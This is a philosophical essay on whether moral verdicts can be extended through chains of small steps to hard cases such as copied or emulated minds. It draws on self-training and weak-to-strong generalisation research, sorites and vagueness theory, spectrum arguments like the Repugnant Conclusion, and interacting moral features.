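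Too much training in each round can also do harm. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a model that learned to label prominence in speech, starting from labels for 1% of the data. When it trained for 50 passes in each round, its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes per round gave the most reliable results.

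### What moral cases may break

All these tasks have correct answers, which the researchers knew and could use to score the model. The rule for adding two numbers is also the same for 100 digits as for 16. Several assumptions behind the results may not hold for moral cases.

The most important assumption is that the right labelling rule changes little, if at all, from step to step. To generate their artificial domains, He and colleagues assume that cases with the same relevant features have the same correct label in every domain. This is plausible for photographs, but in a moral chain it is often the point in dispute. If deleting a mind becomes permissible once a second copy exists, the right verdict changes at C7 even though the first machine stays the same. A defender can reply that "another copy exists" is itself a relevant feature, and that the rule which uses it never changes. But the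 system can't learn how much that feature matters from cases in which no copy exists.

Wang and colleagues' bound allows the rule to change, because their measure of shift, Δ, includes changes in the correct labels. But He and colleagues point out that nobody can measure Δ directly when the intermediate domains have no labels, so a builder couldn't tell whether the bound is small enough to be reassuring or too large to be useful. Testing whether the system's verdicts change smoothly doesn't help, since a wrong rule can also give smooth verdicts.

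Kumar and colleagues also assume that the proportion of yes-cases stays the same in every domain, but in a moral chain it may well change. If ending a being becomes less serious along the chain, each stage should have fewer "wrong" verdicts than the one before, and a system that kept the proportion fixed would be mistaken.

Their bounds are useful only if, at every stage, some rule sorts nearly all the cases by a clear margin. No rule can do this if many of the middle cases are borderline, as Mogensen's reply to Chalmers suggests they could be. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) also notes that the standard theory assumes researchers have observed the intermediate domains rather than constructed them. That assumption doesn't hold for a person with half her neurons replaced by chips, since nobody has yet observed one.

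### Bootstrapping through larger models

Gradual self-training changes the cases while the kind of model stays the same. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) instead kept the tasks the same and increased the size of the model. In its experiments, a small model from the GPT-4 family labelled examples and a larger one learned from those labels. The small model stood in for human supervisors, and the larger one for an AI system more capable than they are.

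The researchers measured the *performance gap recovered*. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 70% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

In bootstrapping, the small model trained a slightly larger one, which trained a third, larger one, which trained the largest. The two intermediate models clearly helped with chess puzzles, but they helped only a little with ordinary language tasks and not at all with reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Predicting preferences is the closest of the three tasks to moral judgement, and on that task the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The researchers concluded that simple bootstrapping wouldn't be enough to align models much smarter than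 their supervisors.

The larger models also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, changing the training so that a large model could stick to its own confident answers raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the difference in size was greatest. On a moral question, though, a confident disagreement could mean that the larger model understands the case better or that it has worse values, and we would have no correct labels to tell us which.

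These models are now old, and later results differ somewhat. Lee and colleagues' work on 100-digit sums shows that a model can improve much further by training on its own labels than the 2023 results might suggest, at least on tasks with one exact answer. Shin and colleagues found that even when a model couldn't keep improving from such labels, training on them briefly gave it a useful start for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a model learns from rewards, and nobody knows what a reliable reward would be for copied minds.

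*Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a reason to be careful when a chain appears to succeed. Its models did well after repeated self-labelling even when their starting labels were random or invalid, so they were probably drawing on what they had learned before the experiment. A builder can check for this by shuffling the human verdicts on the early cases and running the chain again. If the system still reaches the same verdict on the target case, the human verdicts didn't produce it.

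### Fresh human verdicts midway

One safeguard is to bring people back partway along the chain. Combining many easily obtained labels with a few reliable ones is an old idea, which *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) traces to 1990s work on telling apart the senses of a word. Wang and colleagues also mention two 2022 studies that apply it to gradual domain adaptation. One lets the system request labels along the way, and the other supplies labelled examples at the intermediate steps.

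Suppose a chain has ten links, each with an independent 95% chance of holding, and people judge the case after the fifth link. The chain then restarts from their verdict. If they are certain to be right, the chance that the remaining five links all hold is 0.95^5, or 77%, compared with 60% for the whole chain without their verdict. If people are right 90% of the time, the overall chance of success is 70%. If they are right only 70% of the time, it is 54%, which is worse than not asking them. Their verdict helps only if they are right more than 77% of the time, because that is the system's own chance of getting through the first five links.

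This limits the safeguard, because the system took over where human judgement became doubtful. Fresh verdicts are probably best collected just beyond the cases people have already judged, where people can still judge well if they have time, good explanations and the arguments on both sides. They should also judge the cases before seeing the system's labels. New technology may later extend the range of cases people can judge well. If surgeons replace a brain region with electronics, people will be able to meet the patient, and their verdicts on C2 and C3 will deserve more weight than they do now.

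The builder should keep some of the fresh verdicts out of the system's training and use them to test it. Even if people agree with the system on all of 100 randomly chosen cases, it could still disagree with them on roughly 3% of cases overall. If they disagree on many of the test cases, the builder should find out why before extending the chain.

### Tests on cases that people have since judged

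The other safeguard is to test the method where the answer is already known. A simple way to do this is to hide some of the existing human verdicts. The system learns only from C0 and C1 and then labels C2 and C3, and the builder compares those labels with the verdicts that people gave. Kumar and colleagues did much the same with the yearbook photos, using the labels for the later photos only for scoring. The comparison gives an estimate of the error at each link, but the estimate is probably too low, because the links that people can judge are likely to be the easier ones.

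A more demanding version uses history. In July 1978, Louise Brown became the first baby born after in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Many people found the procedure alarming beforehand, but it is now routine in much of the world. A builder could write a chain that starts with surgery to open a blocked fallopian tube, which was already ordinary medicine. In the next case a doctor moves the egg past the blockage. In later cases the egg is fertilised in a dish and spends a minute, an hour and finally several days outside the body. The system would learn only from verdicts people held before 1978, and the builder would compare its verdict on the last case with what people came to think.

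The main practical problem is that any ordinary language model has been trained on text from the decades since 1978, which records how people's views changed. A fair test needs a model trained only on earlier text. Changing the names and details in the story wouldn't be enough, because the model could easily recognise the procedure.

People also learned new facts after 1978, especially that the children were generally healthy. A system that opposed the procedure because of the unknown risk to the child might have been reasoning well. The builder can run the test once with the facts known at the time and once with the later ones. If the system opposes the procedure only when given the earlier facts, its values may be sound.

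The chain could also leave out something that later proved important. A chain about one egg and one couple would leave out spare embryos, which clinics often freeze or discard and which are central to many of the remaining objections.

Those objections also show that the later verdict isn't a fully reliable standard for judging a system's answers. The Catholic Church still rejects in vitro fertilisation, and familiarity might partly explain why the practice is widely accepted. The test therefore measures whether a system can anticipate what people think once they have experience of a practice, which is worth knowing but doesn't establish whether they are right.

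One success would prove little, since guessing between "acceptable" and "wrong" works half the time. With twenty historical cases, guessing would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time. The set should include practices people came to reject as well as ones they came to accept, because otherwise a system that approved of every new technology would get a perfect score. Lobotomy is a good candidate, since its inventor shared a Nobel Prize in 1949 and doctors later abandoned it.

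## When small steps lead to a false conclusion

Testing a chain against known verdicts can show that its conclusion is false, but not which link is at fault. In some chains, nobody can find the fault by inspecting the links either. Suppose a healthy man volunteers to give blood. A nurse may take one drop. If she may take some amount, it seems she may take one more drop. He has about five litres of blood, or roughly 100,000 drops, so about 100,000 of these steps lead to the false conclusion that she may take all of it.

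The last verdict is plainly false, yet no particular drop seems to be the one she must leave. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Robert Williams (2017) mentions this and other sorites series about right and wrong, including ones about how many lies an honest person can tell and how much pain someone can inflict without being cruel. (This is not the Bernard Williams who imagined the body swap.)

### One series, run from both ends

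The best-known moral use of a sorites series concerns abortion. Asgeirsson describes the usual version in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. Suppose abortion is permissible at some early time after conception. A moment's delay can't make it wrong, so it is still permissible a moment later. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that abortion is permissible just before birth. People who offer this argument expect their audience to find that conclusion absurd, and they infer that abortion was wrong even at the early time.

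But this series also works in reverse, like the one about deleting a brain scan. If abortion is wrong just before birth, and a moment can't make the difference, then it is also wrong a moment earlier, and repeating this step eventually makes it wrong the day after conception. Someone who thinks abortion is permissible the day after conception could use the same reasoning to conclude that it is permissible even just before birth. Both arguments use the same pregnancy and tolerance principle, so the series supports neither side. Each side has other arguments, about the nature of the fetus or a woman's rights over her body, that don't depend on small steps.

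Asgeirsson adds that a person who rejects the first verdict but keeps the tolerance principle has to treat other series in the same way. In the blood series, she would have to conclude that the nurse may not take even one drop. Since a similar series leads from almost any permissible act to a terrible one, nothing would be permissible, which is not what opponents of abortion want to show.

The remaining responses are to reject the tolerance principle, deny that so many steps add up to a valid argument, or accept the absurd conclusion, and the slippery slope argument fails under all three.

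Some slippery slope arguments avoid this problem because they are predictions. A campaigner might warn that if hospitals are allowed to delete badly damaged copies of a mind, they will get used to it and start deleting complete ones. This could be true even if the moral difference between the two is enormous. The prediction needs evidence about how hospitals behave, but it doesn't rely on the tolerance principle.

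### What theories of vagueness advise

Most philosophers reject the tolerance principle but disagree about what replaces it. For someone who has to act, the disagreement matters most in borderline cases, where a concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

In an example from Robert Williams, Mary and Fred are standing for party president. You once talked to Mary and remember exactly what you told her, but your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. The example assumes that a promise always binds, so if you promised Mary your vote, you ought to vote for her. Otherwise you ought to vote for Fred, because you have since learned that his policies are much better. You already know all the facts, so further investigation can't settle whether you made a promise.

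**A sharp boundary that nobody can know.** Timothy Williamson holds that every vague word has an exact boundary. The boundary depends on how people use the word, but the dependence is too complicated for anyone to work out. On this view, either you promised or you didn't, and one link in the blood series is false. You are therefore much like someone who has forgotten what she told Mary, and you can weigh the chance that you promised against what is at stake.

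This is the most usable advice, but many people can't believe the theory behind it. Asgeirsson reports the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau's objection that the theory leaves implausibly many moral truths that nobody could ever discover. The theory also has the strange implication that a slightly different pattern of speech among strangers could have changed whether you owe Mary your vote.

**Several acceptable boundaries.** According to another theory, *supervaluationism*, people's use of a word leaves more than one boundary acceptable. A claim is true if it holds on every acceptable boundary, false if it fails on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. Suppose the acceptable boundaries for taking too much blood all lie between one litre and two. Then it is true that the nurse may take half a litre and false that she may take three. Whether she may take a litre and a half is indeterminate.

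Each acceptable boundary has a last permissible drop, so it is true that there is a last permissible drop, even though it is not true of any particular drop that it is the last. Defenders say a vague boundary should behave this way. Critics find it hard to see how there can be a last drop if no particular drop can truly be called the last.

Under the rule Robert Williams works out in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), people in this position have to choose arbitrarily how to settle the question, and the choice then limits what they may do later. If you vote for Fred on the grounds that you never promised, you can't tell Mary next week that you did promise and expect a favour in return. That limit is sensible, but choosing arbitrarily is harder to accept when somebody's life depends on the choice. Several philosophers make a related complaint about theories that locate vagueness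 only in language. They argue that a moral question seems to need an answer based on reasons, and choosing how to use a word doesn't supply any.

**Degrees of truth.** Perhaps "she may take this much" is completely true at one litre, completely false at two, and partly true in between. Suppose its degree of truth falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 100 steps of ten millilitres. On a common version of this theory, "if A, then B" falls short of complete truth by the amount that A is truer than B. Each link is then true to degree 0.99, which explains why each one looks right.

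The shortfalls can add up, however. A conclusion ten links from a completely true start must be true to at least degree 0.9, but one 100 links away can be completely false. If this is right, a short chain of cases deserves a good deal of trust, but a long one deserves none even if its links are equally good.

The theory's numbers are hard to justify, since it is unclear what would make a claim true to degree 0.62 and not 0.63. The theory also seems to need a sharp boundary between complete truth and near truth. And it is most useful in easy cases, where a claim is nearly true and you can safely act on it. If "I promised" is only half true, the theory describes your difficulty but doesn't resolve it.

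**Boundaries that shift with context.** Diana Raffman's experiments showed that order affects how people name colours. According to her theory of sorites series, when a judge working through the blood series switches from "permissible" to "wrong", she also becomes disposed to apply "wrong" to the last few amounts she allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this change a "backward spread". Because the boundary moves back as she switches, she never gives different verdicts on two neighbouring amounts while considering them together.

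Critics reply that this explains how a person behaves when going through the series, but not what is wrong with the argument, which doesn't depend on anyone going through it. It also gives little guidance. It predicts that your view about the promise will depend on what you have just been thinking about, but your duty to Mary, if you have one, presumably doesn't change with your thoughts.

According to a more radical theory, every step is good, and the mistake is to chain them together. Asgeirsson describes a version by the philosopher Elia Zardini, in which you may infer the next verdict from one you have independent reason to accept, but not from one you accept only because you inferred it. This has a serious drawback, because what follows from a claim's consequences would no longer always follow from the claim itself. Even so, the theory suggests a cautious rule of extending a verdict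 only one step beyond the last case you can judge on its merits, and people can follow that rule without accepting the logic.

### When both answers describe the same thing

Derek Parfit had a different response. He thought that in some middle cases of his combined spectrum, whether you survive is an empty question. In Pummer's version, Derek walks into an operating room and a scientist flips some of 100 switches, each of which slightly weakens the physical and psychological connections between Derek and the person who walks out.

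Suppose she flips 50. Parfit would say that we can know exactly how strongly the person who walks out is connected to Derek, and that there is nothing else to know. "He is Derek" and "he is not Derek" are two descriptions of one outcome. Choosing between them is like deciding whether a country that has changed its borders and government is still the same country.

Pummer finds this convincing for heaps. Once we know how many grains there are and how they are arranged, calling the pile a heap adds no further fact. The same is true of calling someone rich once we know how much money he has. We could pick an exact number of grains as the minimum for a heap, and nobody would find the boundary mysterious.

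He thinks the answer is much harder to accept for consciousness. When an anaesthetist puts a patient under very gradually, we may not be able to tell when the patient stops being conscious, but at each moment it seems that there either is or isn't something it is like to be her. These look like two different states of the world. Many people feel the same about their own survival. Pummer argues that "better than" is like consciousness in this way, because whether one outcome is better than another seems to be more than a choice of description.

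He allows that questions about consciousness, survival and "better than" may not always have determinate answers. It may be unsettled today whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, but a battle and no battle are still two different possibilities. Similarly, it could be unsettled which of two possibilities holds for the patient, whereas with the heap there was only one possibility.

The distinction is useful for the step from C3 to C4 of the copied-mind chain, where chips go from doing the work of half the woman's neurons to doing the work of all of them. Suppose surgeons make the change in 50 stages and have reached 75%.

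- *Does she still have a human brain?* This question is probably empty. Anyone who knows which neurons remain knows all there is to know about it. A judge who thinks living tissue matters has reason to let it matter by degrees, but no reason to change his verdict at the point where "human brain" stops sounding right.
- *Is she the woman who first came in for surgery?* Parfit would call this empty too, since her memories and character are intact and only part of the physical connection has gone. She might disagree, having wanted to know beforehand whether she would wake up. As with Williams's body swap, though, the answer doesn't settle whether killing her is wrong.
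- *Does she have experiences?* If Pummer is right, this is not an empty question. Either somebody is there to lose something or nobody is.

The theories of vagueness seem less plausible when applied to the question about experience. If there is a sharp boundary, one stage of the surgery, perhaps affecting only one neuron, ends her experience, which Chalmers found very implausible. If there are several admissible boundaries, the answer depends on how we choose to use the word "experience", and that choice hardly seems able to settle whether she experiences anything. If truth comes in degrees, it might be half true that she sees bright red. That is different from its being true that she sees pale red, so she needn't be like Chalmers's Joe, but it is very hard to imagine what its being half true would involve.

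If Mogensen is right that experience can have borderline cases, even this question may have no yes-or-no answer. Judges who answer "unclear" at C3 could then mean different things. One may think that we have two names for a single state of affairs, so there is nothing more to find out. Another may think that she either suffers or doesn't, and that nothing settles which. Researchers should ask which they mean, because the second view is a much stronger reason for caution.

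### Trading small losses for large gains

In a *spectrum argument*, each step makes one thing slightly worse and another much better. The most famous one leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. It starts with ten billion people whose quality of life is very high, say 100 on a scale where a life at 1 is barely worth living. According to the argument, it would be better if ten times as many people existed at a quality of 99, and better still if ten times as many as that existed at 98. After 99 such steps there are 10^109 people, all with lives barely worth living, and this world is supposedly better than the first.

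Some people would reject the first step because they don't think adding people makes things better, but similar arguments don't involve extra people. In one by the philosopher Larry Temkin, the first case is two years of torture, and each step makes the pain slightly milder but twice as long. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the last case, the discomfort of a hangnail throughout an extremely long life, seems much better than two years of torture.

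Parfit denied that his argument was a sorites argument, like the one about the heap of sand. He said that each step in a sorites argument is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step in his is supposed to make things better, so objections to sorites arguments are irrelevant to his.

Pummer shows that this reply is too quick, by rebuilding the argument so that it has a tolerance premise.

1. Let X be the original ten billion people with a quality of life of 100.
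2. Some population at quality 100 is better than X, for instance a larger one.
3. If some population at one level is better than X, then some population at the next level down is also better than X.
4. Therefore some population at quality 1 is better than X.

The third line is the tolerance premise. Anyone who accepts the original argument has to accept this premise too, because it follows from two of that argument's assumptions. The first is that a large enough gain in numbers always makes up for a slight loss of quality. The second is that "better than" is *transitive*, so that if C is better than B and B is better than A, C is better than A. The argument has the form of a sorites even though each step is an improvement.

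Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, constructs a spectrum argument that vagueness clearly defeats. He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. A two-hour pleasure that is very slightly less intense than an hour of ecstasy seems to outdo it, since the drop in intensity seems too small to stop the longer pleasure from being ecstatic. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a barely noticeable pleasure that lasts for ages outdoes the hour of ecstasy. That is impossible, because a barely noticeable pleasure isn't ecstatic for even a second.

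The mistake here is easy to find. The argument is really a sorites that depends on the vagueness of "ecstatic". Yet each step is supposed to be an improvement, as in Parfit's argument, so the difference he pointed out isn't enough to show that a spectrum argument avoids this mistake.

Thomas suggests that "better than" may be vague in the same way. Each step in the Repugnant Conclusion could then be true or nearly true, meaning that it holds on all or nearly all acceptable ways of making "better than" precise. This would explain why people find the steps convincing, and why relying on one or two of them does little harm while relying on 99 can lead to a false conclusion. The solution also requires little extra theory, because we need some account of vagueness anyway.

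Temkin objects that a spectrum argument moves in the wrong direction to be a sorites series. A sorites series about ecstasy passes through weaker and weaker pleasures until it reaches one that isn't ecstatic, as one would expect. But a spectrum argument passes through better and better outcomes until it reaches one that isn't better than the first. Thomas answers that, on his view, the outcomes don't definitely keep getting better. Instead, the share of acceptable meanings of "better than" on which the latest outcome beats the first gradually shrinks from all of them to none.

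Asgeirsson defends Temkin on different grounds. In the heap argument, we accept that a middling pile is a heap mainly because we have already accepted the pile before it. In Temkin's series, we can see that the longer of any two neighbouring pains is worse, without relying on earlier steps. Because each step has its own support, even Zardini's weakened logic would not block the argument. Asgeirsson concludes that we must either change our minds about how pain affects the value of a life or give up the transitivity of "better than".

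This is a strong point if we can judge every step separately, as we probably can near the start. But near the end of the population series, a judge has to compare 10^108 lives with ten times as many, and it is doubtful that anyone can do that reliably. She may just be repeating a rule that worked with smaller numbers. Thomas can also reply that his theory predicts that each step will seem better, so having that impression 99 times doesn't refute it.

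Pummer still argues that vagueness doesn't remove the puzzle as it does with heaps of sand, because "yes" and "no" seem to be two real possibilities when we ask whether one thing is better than another. He also argues that refusing the exchange at any level implies hypersensitivity, since no gain in numbers could then make up for a slight loss of quality. Being unsure where this happens doesn't make it easier to believe. Thomas has shown that vagueness can defeat a spectrum argument, though he leaves open how much it explains in each case. Pummer's objections show that appealing to vagueness may have greater drawbacks in ethics than it does with heaps of sand.

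A builder whose chain trades living brain tissue for extra years of life should therefore ask a separate group of judges to compare the first case directly with the last. If they reject the total exchange although others approved every step, at least one step is mistaken, the direct comparison is mistaken, or "better than" is not transitive. The last possibility would also affect choices outside this chain, because people could no longer choose among many options by discarding the worse of each pair. The result could depend on which pairs they compared first.

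### Acting in the borderline region

None of this settles what a hospital should do with a patient who is 75% chips. Bales (2017) remarks that even when philosophers agree that it is indeterminate whether an act is permissible, it is unclear how that can guide anyone.

The hospital could suspend judgement. This is honest, and does little harm if nobody has to act yet. It also avoids giving an AI system a confident label for a case that has no clear answer. But the machine is either running or not, so declining to decide leaves the outcome to the default or to whoever controls the switch. It is also unclear what attitude suspending judgement involves. In a draft of his paper on indeterminacy, Williams says there is little consensus about what someone should think of a claim that she knows to be indeterminate. And the range of cases in which to suspend judgement has vague edges too. If a patient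 who is 60% chips is a borderline case, it is hard to deny that one who is 59% chips is also borderline.

A second policy is to err on the side of caution. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty sometimes argue that if it is wrong to cause something, it is also wrong to risk causing it. Robert Williams notes that this principle could be extended from risky cases to indeterminate ones. The hospital would then keep the machine running unless turning it off would definitely not be a killing.

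The policy is attractive when one error is far worse than the other, but for the same reason it is hard to limit. Suppose the hospital treats the borderline case as uncertain, as Williamson does, and thinks that wrongly ending her is 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping the machine running. If *p* is the chance that ending her is wrong, the hospital should keep the machine running whenever 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or whenever *p* exceeds 1/101, which is just under 1%. That threshold could protect many files that almost everybody would be willing to delete.

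The other error may also be serious. If another patient will die without the machine, keeping it running is no longer obviously the cautious choice. The abortion debate has the same difficulty. Opponents of abortion can describe refusing one as the safer error while the status of the fetus is unclear. Supporters can answer that forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy is a grave wrong if the fetus is not yet a person. The policy can't settle which error is safer, because that requires a separate moral judgement.

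The hospital, or more likely a legislature, could instead draw a line by convention, as most countries do with the voting age. A convention is public and predictable, and it stops anybody from moving the boundary one small step at a time. The philosopher Warren Quinn recommends something similar for individuals. He imagines a man wearing a device with 1,001 settings, from no pain to agony. The man receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. If he accepts every offer, he ends up at a setting he would give back all the money to escape. Quinn's advice, much like the fence for Gandhi's pills, is to pick a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

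The drawback of drawing a line is that nearly identical cases end up being treated differently. Vague rules have the same problem. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, whose argument Asgeirsson summarises, imagines a row of defendants who must by law be prosecuted "within a reasonable time", each of whom has waited a day longer than the last. Somewhere along the row, a court has to try one defendant and release the next. With an exact limit, both would at least know where they stood. But Endicott points out that an exact limit can be arbitrary too, because it may ignore the reasons for having the law. For example, under an 18-month limit, a court would have to release a defendant whose complicated case reasonably needed 19.

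A line for copied minds could also be abused. If the law protected only patients who still had at least a quarter of their living neurons, a hospital could remove a patient's protection by replacing a few more. A more cautious line that covered everyone up to C4 would prevent this, but it would also keep some machines running for no good reason.

Even a well-placed boundary can mislead people later. Parfit warned that an arbitrarily chosen boundary can't justify any claim about what matters. An AI system trained on court decisions couldn't distinguish those that rested on a convention from the others, and might treat a difference of a few neurons as what separates a person from a thing. Anyone looking for anchor cases should therefore leave out verdicts that depend on an arbitrary boundary.

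## When similar cases deserve different verdicts

Suppose a hospital stores an encrypted scan of a woman's brain. If an engineer deletes 32 bytes from the middle of the scan, she might lose the memory of an afternoon. Deleting the only key that unlocks the file would remove the same amount of data, but nobody could ever run her again.

If a builder ordered her cases by the amount of data lost, the verdicts would jump at the key, and she might wrongly suspect the judges of a mistake. She could also make the opposite mistake of trusting verdicts that change smoothly when the judges are following a feature that no longer matters.

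### Cutoffs that are no mystery

Pummer describes several kinds of cutoff that involve nothing puzzling.

Some properties have a boundary built into their definition. One grain makes the difference between a pile that has at least a hundred grains and one that doesn't, and this needs no further explanation. Similarly, a copied mind stops being an "exact copy" as soon as one memory differs. If the verdicts jump at that point, the builder of the chain can drop the phrase and instead say how many memories differ. If the jump then disappears, it was caused by the phrase.

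Other boundaries come from the law. Where the voting age is 18, someone who has just turned 18 can vote and someone a day younger can't. In Pummer's explanation, the large difference between them is that one is at least 18 where the law admits people of that age, and the other is under 18 where the law excludes people under 18. The day's difference in age isn't enough by itself. To recognise this kind of boundary, the builder can move the legal cutoff and ask the judges again. If the verdicts move with it, the judges are reporting the law, and their answers are little evidence of what it ought to be.

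A small change can also trigger large ones. A feather that lands on a perfectly balanced scale may tip it and knock over a row of dominoes. Pummer's best example is a brick building. Someone who carefully lifts a brick off the top disturbs nothing else, but someone who pulls a brick of the same size from the middle may cause many further changes that together destroy the building.

Deleting an encryption key is a small change that can trigger much larger ones, and these may explain why the verdict jumps between two similar cases. We can test this by blocking the further changes and seeing whether the jump remains. If the engineers have a spare key, deleting the first one is trivial, and the verdict should match that of the neighbouring cases. Anyone building a chain of cases who suspects a trigger should also measure the difference between two cases by everything the change brings about,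 since counting bytes misses nearly all of it.

It would be puzzling if removing a building's top brick disturbed nothing and still turned the building into something else. Pummer's worry about sharp moral jumps concerns cases like this.

### Features that interact

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels compared two men who want their young cousins dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought they behaved equally badly, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die.

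Shelly Kagan criticized this kind of argument in *The additive fallacy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he objected to Rachels's assumption that if a feature matters anywhere, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. Kagan traced this to the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features. If features interact, the difference between killing and letting die could matter in a hospital but not in Smith's bathroom.

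Every link that changes one feature is a pair of this kind, so the objection applies to chains. Judges who don't care at C5 whether the woman's chips are in her head or in a cabinet might still care if the cabinet belonged to someone who wanted to blackmail her.

The bathroom cases may also be a poor test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* mentions Trammell's criticism that the men's malice is so overwhelming that people can't detect a smaller difference between the cases. A builder could have the same problem if she tested whether living tissue matters with a story about a man who kills for fun. If nearly every answer is at the worst end of the scale, she should test the feature again in a milder story.

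Hill's *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* discusses other pairs of cases that differ only in killing and letting die, but in which killing does seem worse. He concludes that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken, and that the mistake needs an explanation. If Kagan is right, both intuitions could be correct, because the difference could matter in one setting but not in the other.

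Consent is a clearer example for copied minds, because software is easy to edit. In the invented figures below, the woman is a program, as in C6, and each percentage is the share of judges who call it wrong for the hospital to delete her.

| | She objects | She agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tampered with her wishes | 90 | 25 |
| The hospital has tampered with them | 92 | 88 |

Her agreement lowers the figure by 65 points in one row and by 4 in the other. A builder who tested consent only in the first row would conclude that it matters a great deal, and an AI system trained on that row might accept the agreement of someone the hospital had edited to agree. If the editing happened in tiny steps, the system's verdicts could stay smooth throughout. Testing a change at more than one point in the chain reveals such interactions, as it did for the judge who accepted either a living brain or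 a living body.

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, thinks reasons work like this everywhere. He explains this view, *holism about reasons*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*. A feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. Normally, if something looks red to you, that is a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the thing's looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. In one of Dancy's moral examples, it is usually good to wipe a suffering man's brow, but the sweat on a torturer's brow from his work is no reason to wipe it.

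One reply is to write the exceptions into the reason, so that a promise counts in favour of keeping it as long as the promised act isn't immoral and nobody extracted the promise by force. Dancy answers that these additions are *enabling conditions*, which allow the promise to be a reason but aren't themselves reasons to keep it.

I think a better reply for the generalist is that a few basic reasons never vary and the rest derive from them. Defenders of W. D. Ross, who listed several basic duties, respond this way. The woman's agreement would then count only when it expresses what she herself wants, and respect for what she wants would count in the same way in every case. This explains the table neatly. But it helps the builder less than it seems to, because the builder has to know about tampering before she can tell that "she agrees" was the wrong name for the feature.

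Particularists, who doubt that morality rests on general principles, hold that no finite rule determines when a feature of a case gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons combine. Selim Berker (2007) raises a deeper objection, arguing that these two claims together leave particularists with no coherent notion of a reason.

There is also a dispute about whether interaction is incompatible with adding things up. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks it isn't. He uses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. No single value for happiness fits both. The simplest additive rule is

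v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

where v is the value of a state of affairs. Brown points out that this rule is absurd anyway. If Y is the same as X, it gives v(X) = 2v(X), so everything has a value of zero. The mistake is to count whatever X and Y share twice. His corrected rule is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y or not X)

If X is "she is virtuous" and Y is "she is happy", the last term is the value of her being either happy or not virtuous. The corresponding term for a vicious person can have a different value, so the rule fits the Kantian view. Brown suggests that Kagan should have called his target the "Naive Additive Fallacy". Schwarz also defends adding in *Is value additive?*, assuming that some things are good or bad in their own right and others only derivatively.

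Brown's correction preserves additivity but does not rescue Rachels's argument, because Kagan's objection to that argument requires only that happiness can make a different contribution in each setting, and the correction allows this.

Dancy allows that sometimes nobody could see the right answer to a hard case without working up to it from other cases. He objects only to inferring that a feature must matter in one case because it mattered in another. On his view, a judge can use a chain to learn what to look for in the target case, but she still has to examine that case itself.

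### Effects of number

Suppose a woman is allowed to copy herself, and each copy has a vote. One more voter hardly matters in a large country, but a million copies who all support the same candidate could decide the election.

If ten million other people each vote by tossing a fair coin, and *n* copies all vote for one candidate, her chance of winning is roughly Φ(*n*/√10,000,000), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

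| Copies voting for her | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.01% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain |

No added copy raises her chance by more than about 0.013 percentage points. A judge who considers the copies one at a time could therefore allow them all and end up with a country where one woman's opinion settles everything.

Real voters don't toss coins, and the candidate might otherwise lose by 400,000 votes. In that case, the 400,001st copy gives her the victory. Nobody knows the margin until after the count, and that copy has done nothing the others haven't, so it would be odd to allow 400,000 copies to vote and blame the next one.

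Pummer quotes Parfit's remark that the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. Many slight differences can likewise add up to a very large one. This can happen without any vagueness, as it does in the table, where the chances are exact.

The sign to look for is a total that matters but is missing from the description of each link. Here the total is one person's share of the vote. The builder can state the total in every case, space the cases by factors of ten, and ask whether the woman may make as many voting copies as she likes, which resembles the question about everybody skipping the queue.

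A difference in number can also justify a sharp change in verdict. Suppose 1,000 machines run the same woman in lockstep and a technician switches them off one after another. Someone who thinks at C7 that ending one copy isn't like killing her, because her memories and plans carry on elsewhere, can say the same of the first 999. That person should change their verdict at the last machine, because her memories and plans no longer carry on anywhere, although the technician does exactly what he did before. (Someone who believes that each machine has its own stream of experience will object much earlier.) A system that had learned from the first 999 verdicts that switching off a machine is harmless would wrongly apply that verdict to the last one, the only one whose shutdown kills her.

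### Two chains that meet at one being

The chain about a copied mind starts with an ordinary adult, who has a claim of her own not to be killed. If each change is too small to remove that claim, she still has it at C6, as a program in a simulated body. The following chain starts with a simpler program and builds up to the same being. In each case, judges say whether the program has any claim of its own against deletion.

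| Case | What the engineers have added |
|---|---|
| P0 (anchor) | Nothing: it is a chess program on a laptop |
| P1 | It learns from its own games |
| P2 | It talks to its opponents about how they are playing |
| P3 | It controls a character who looks for food and avoids injury in a simulated world |
| P4 | The character remembers its past, makes plans and asks people not to delete it |
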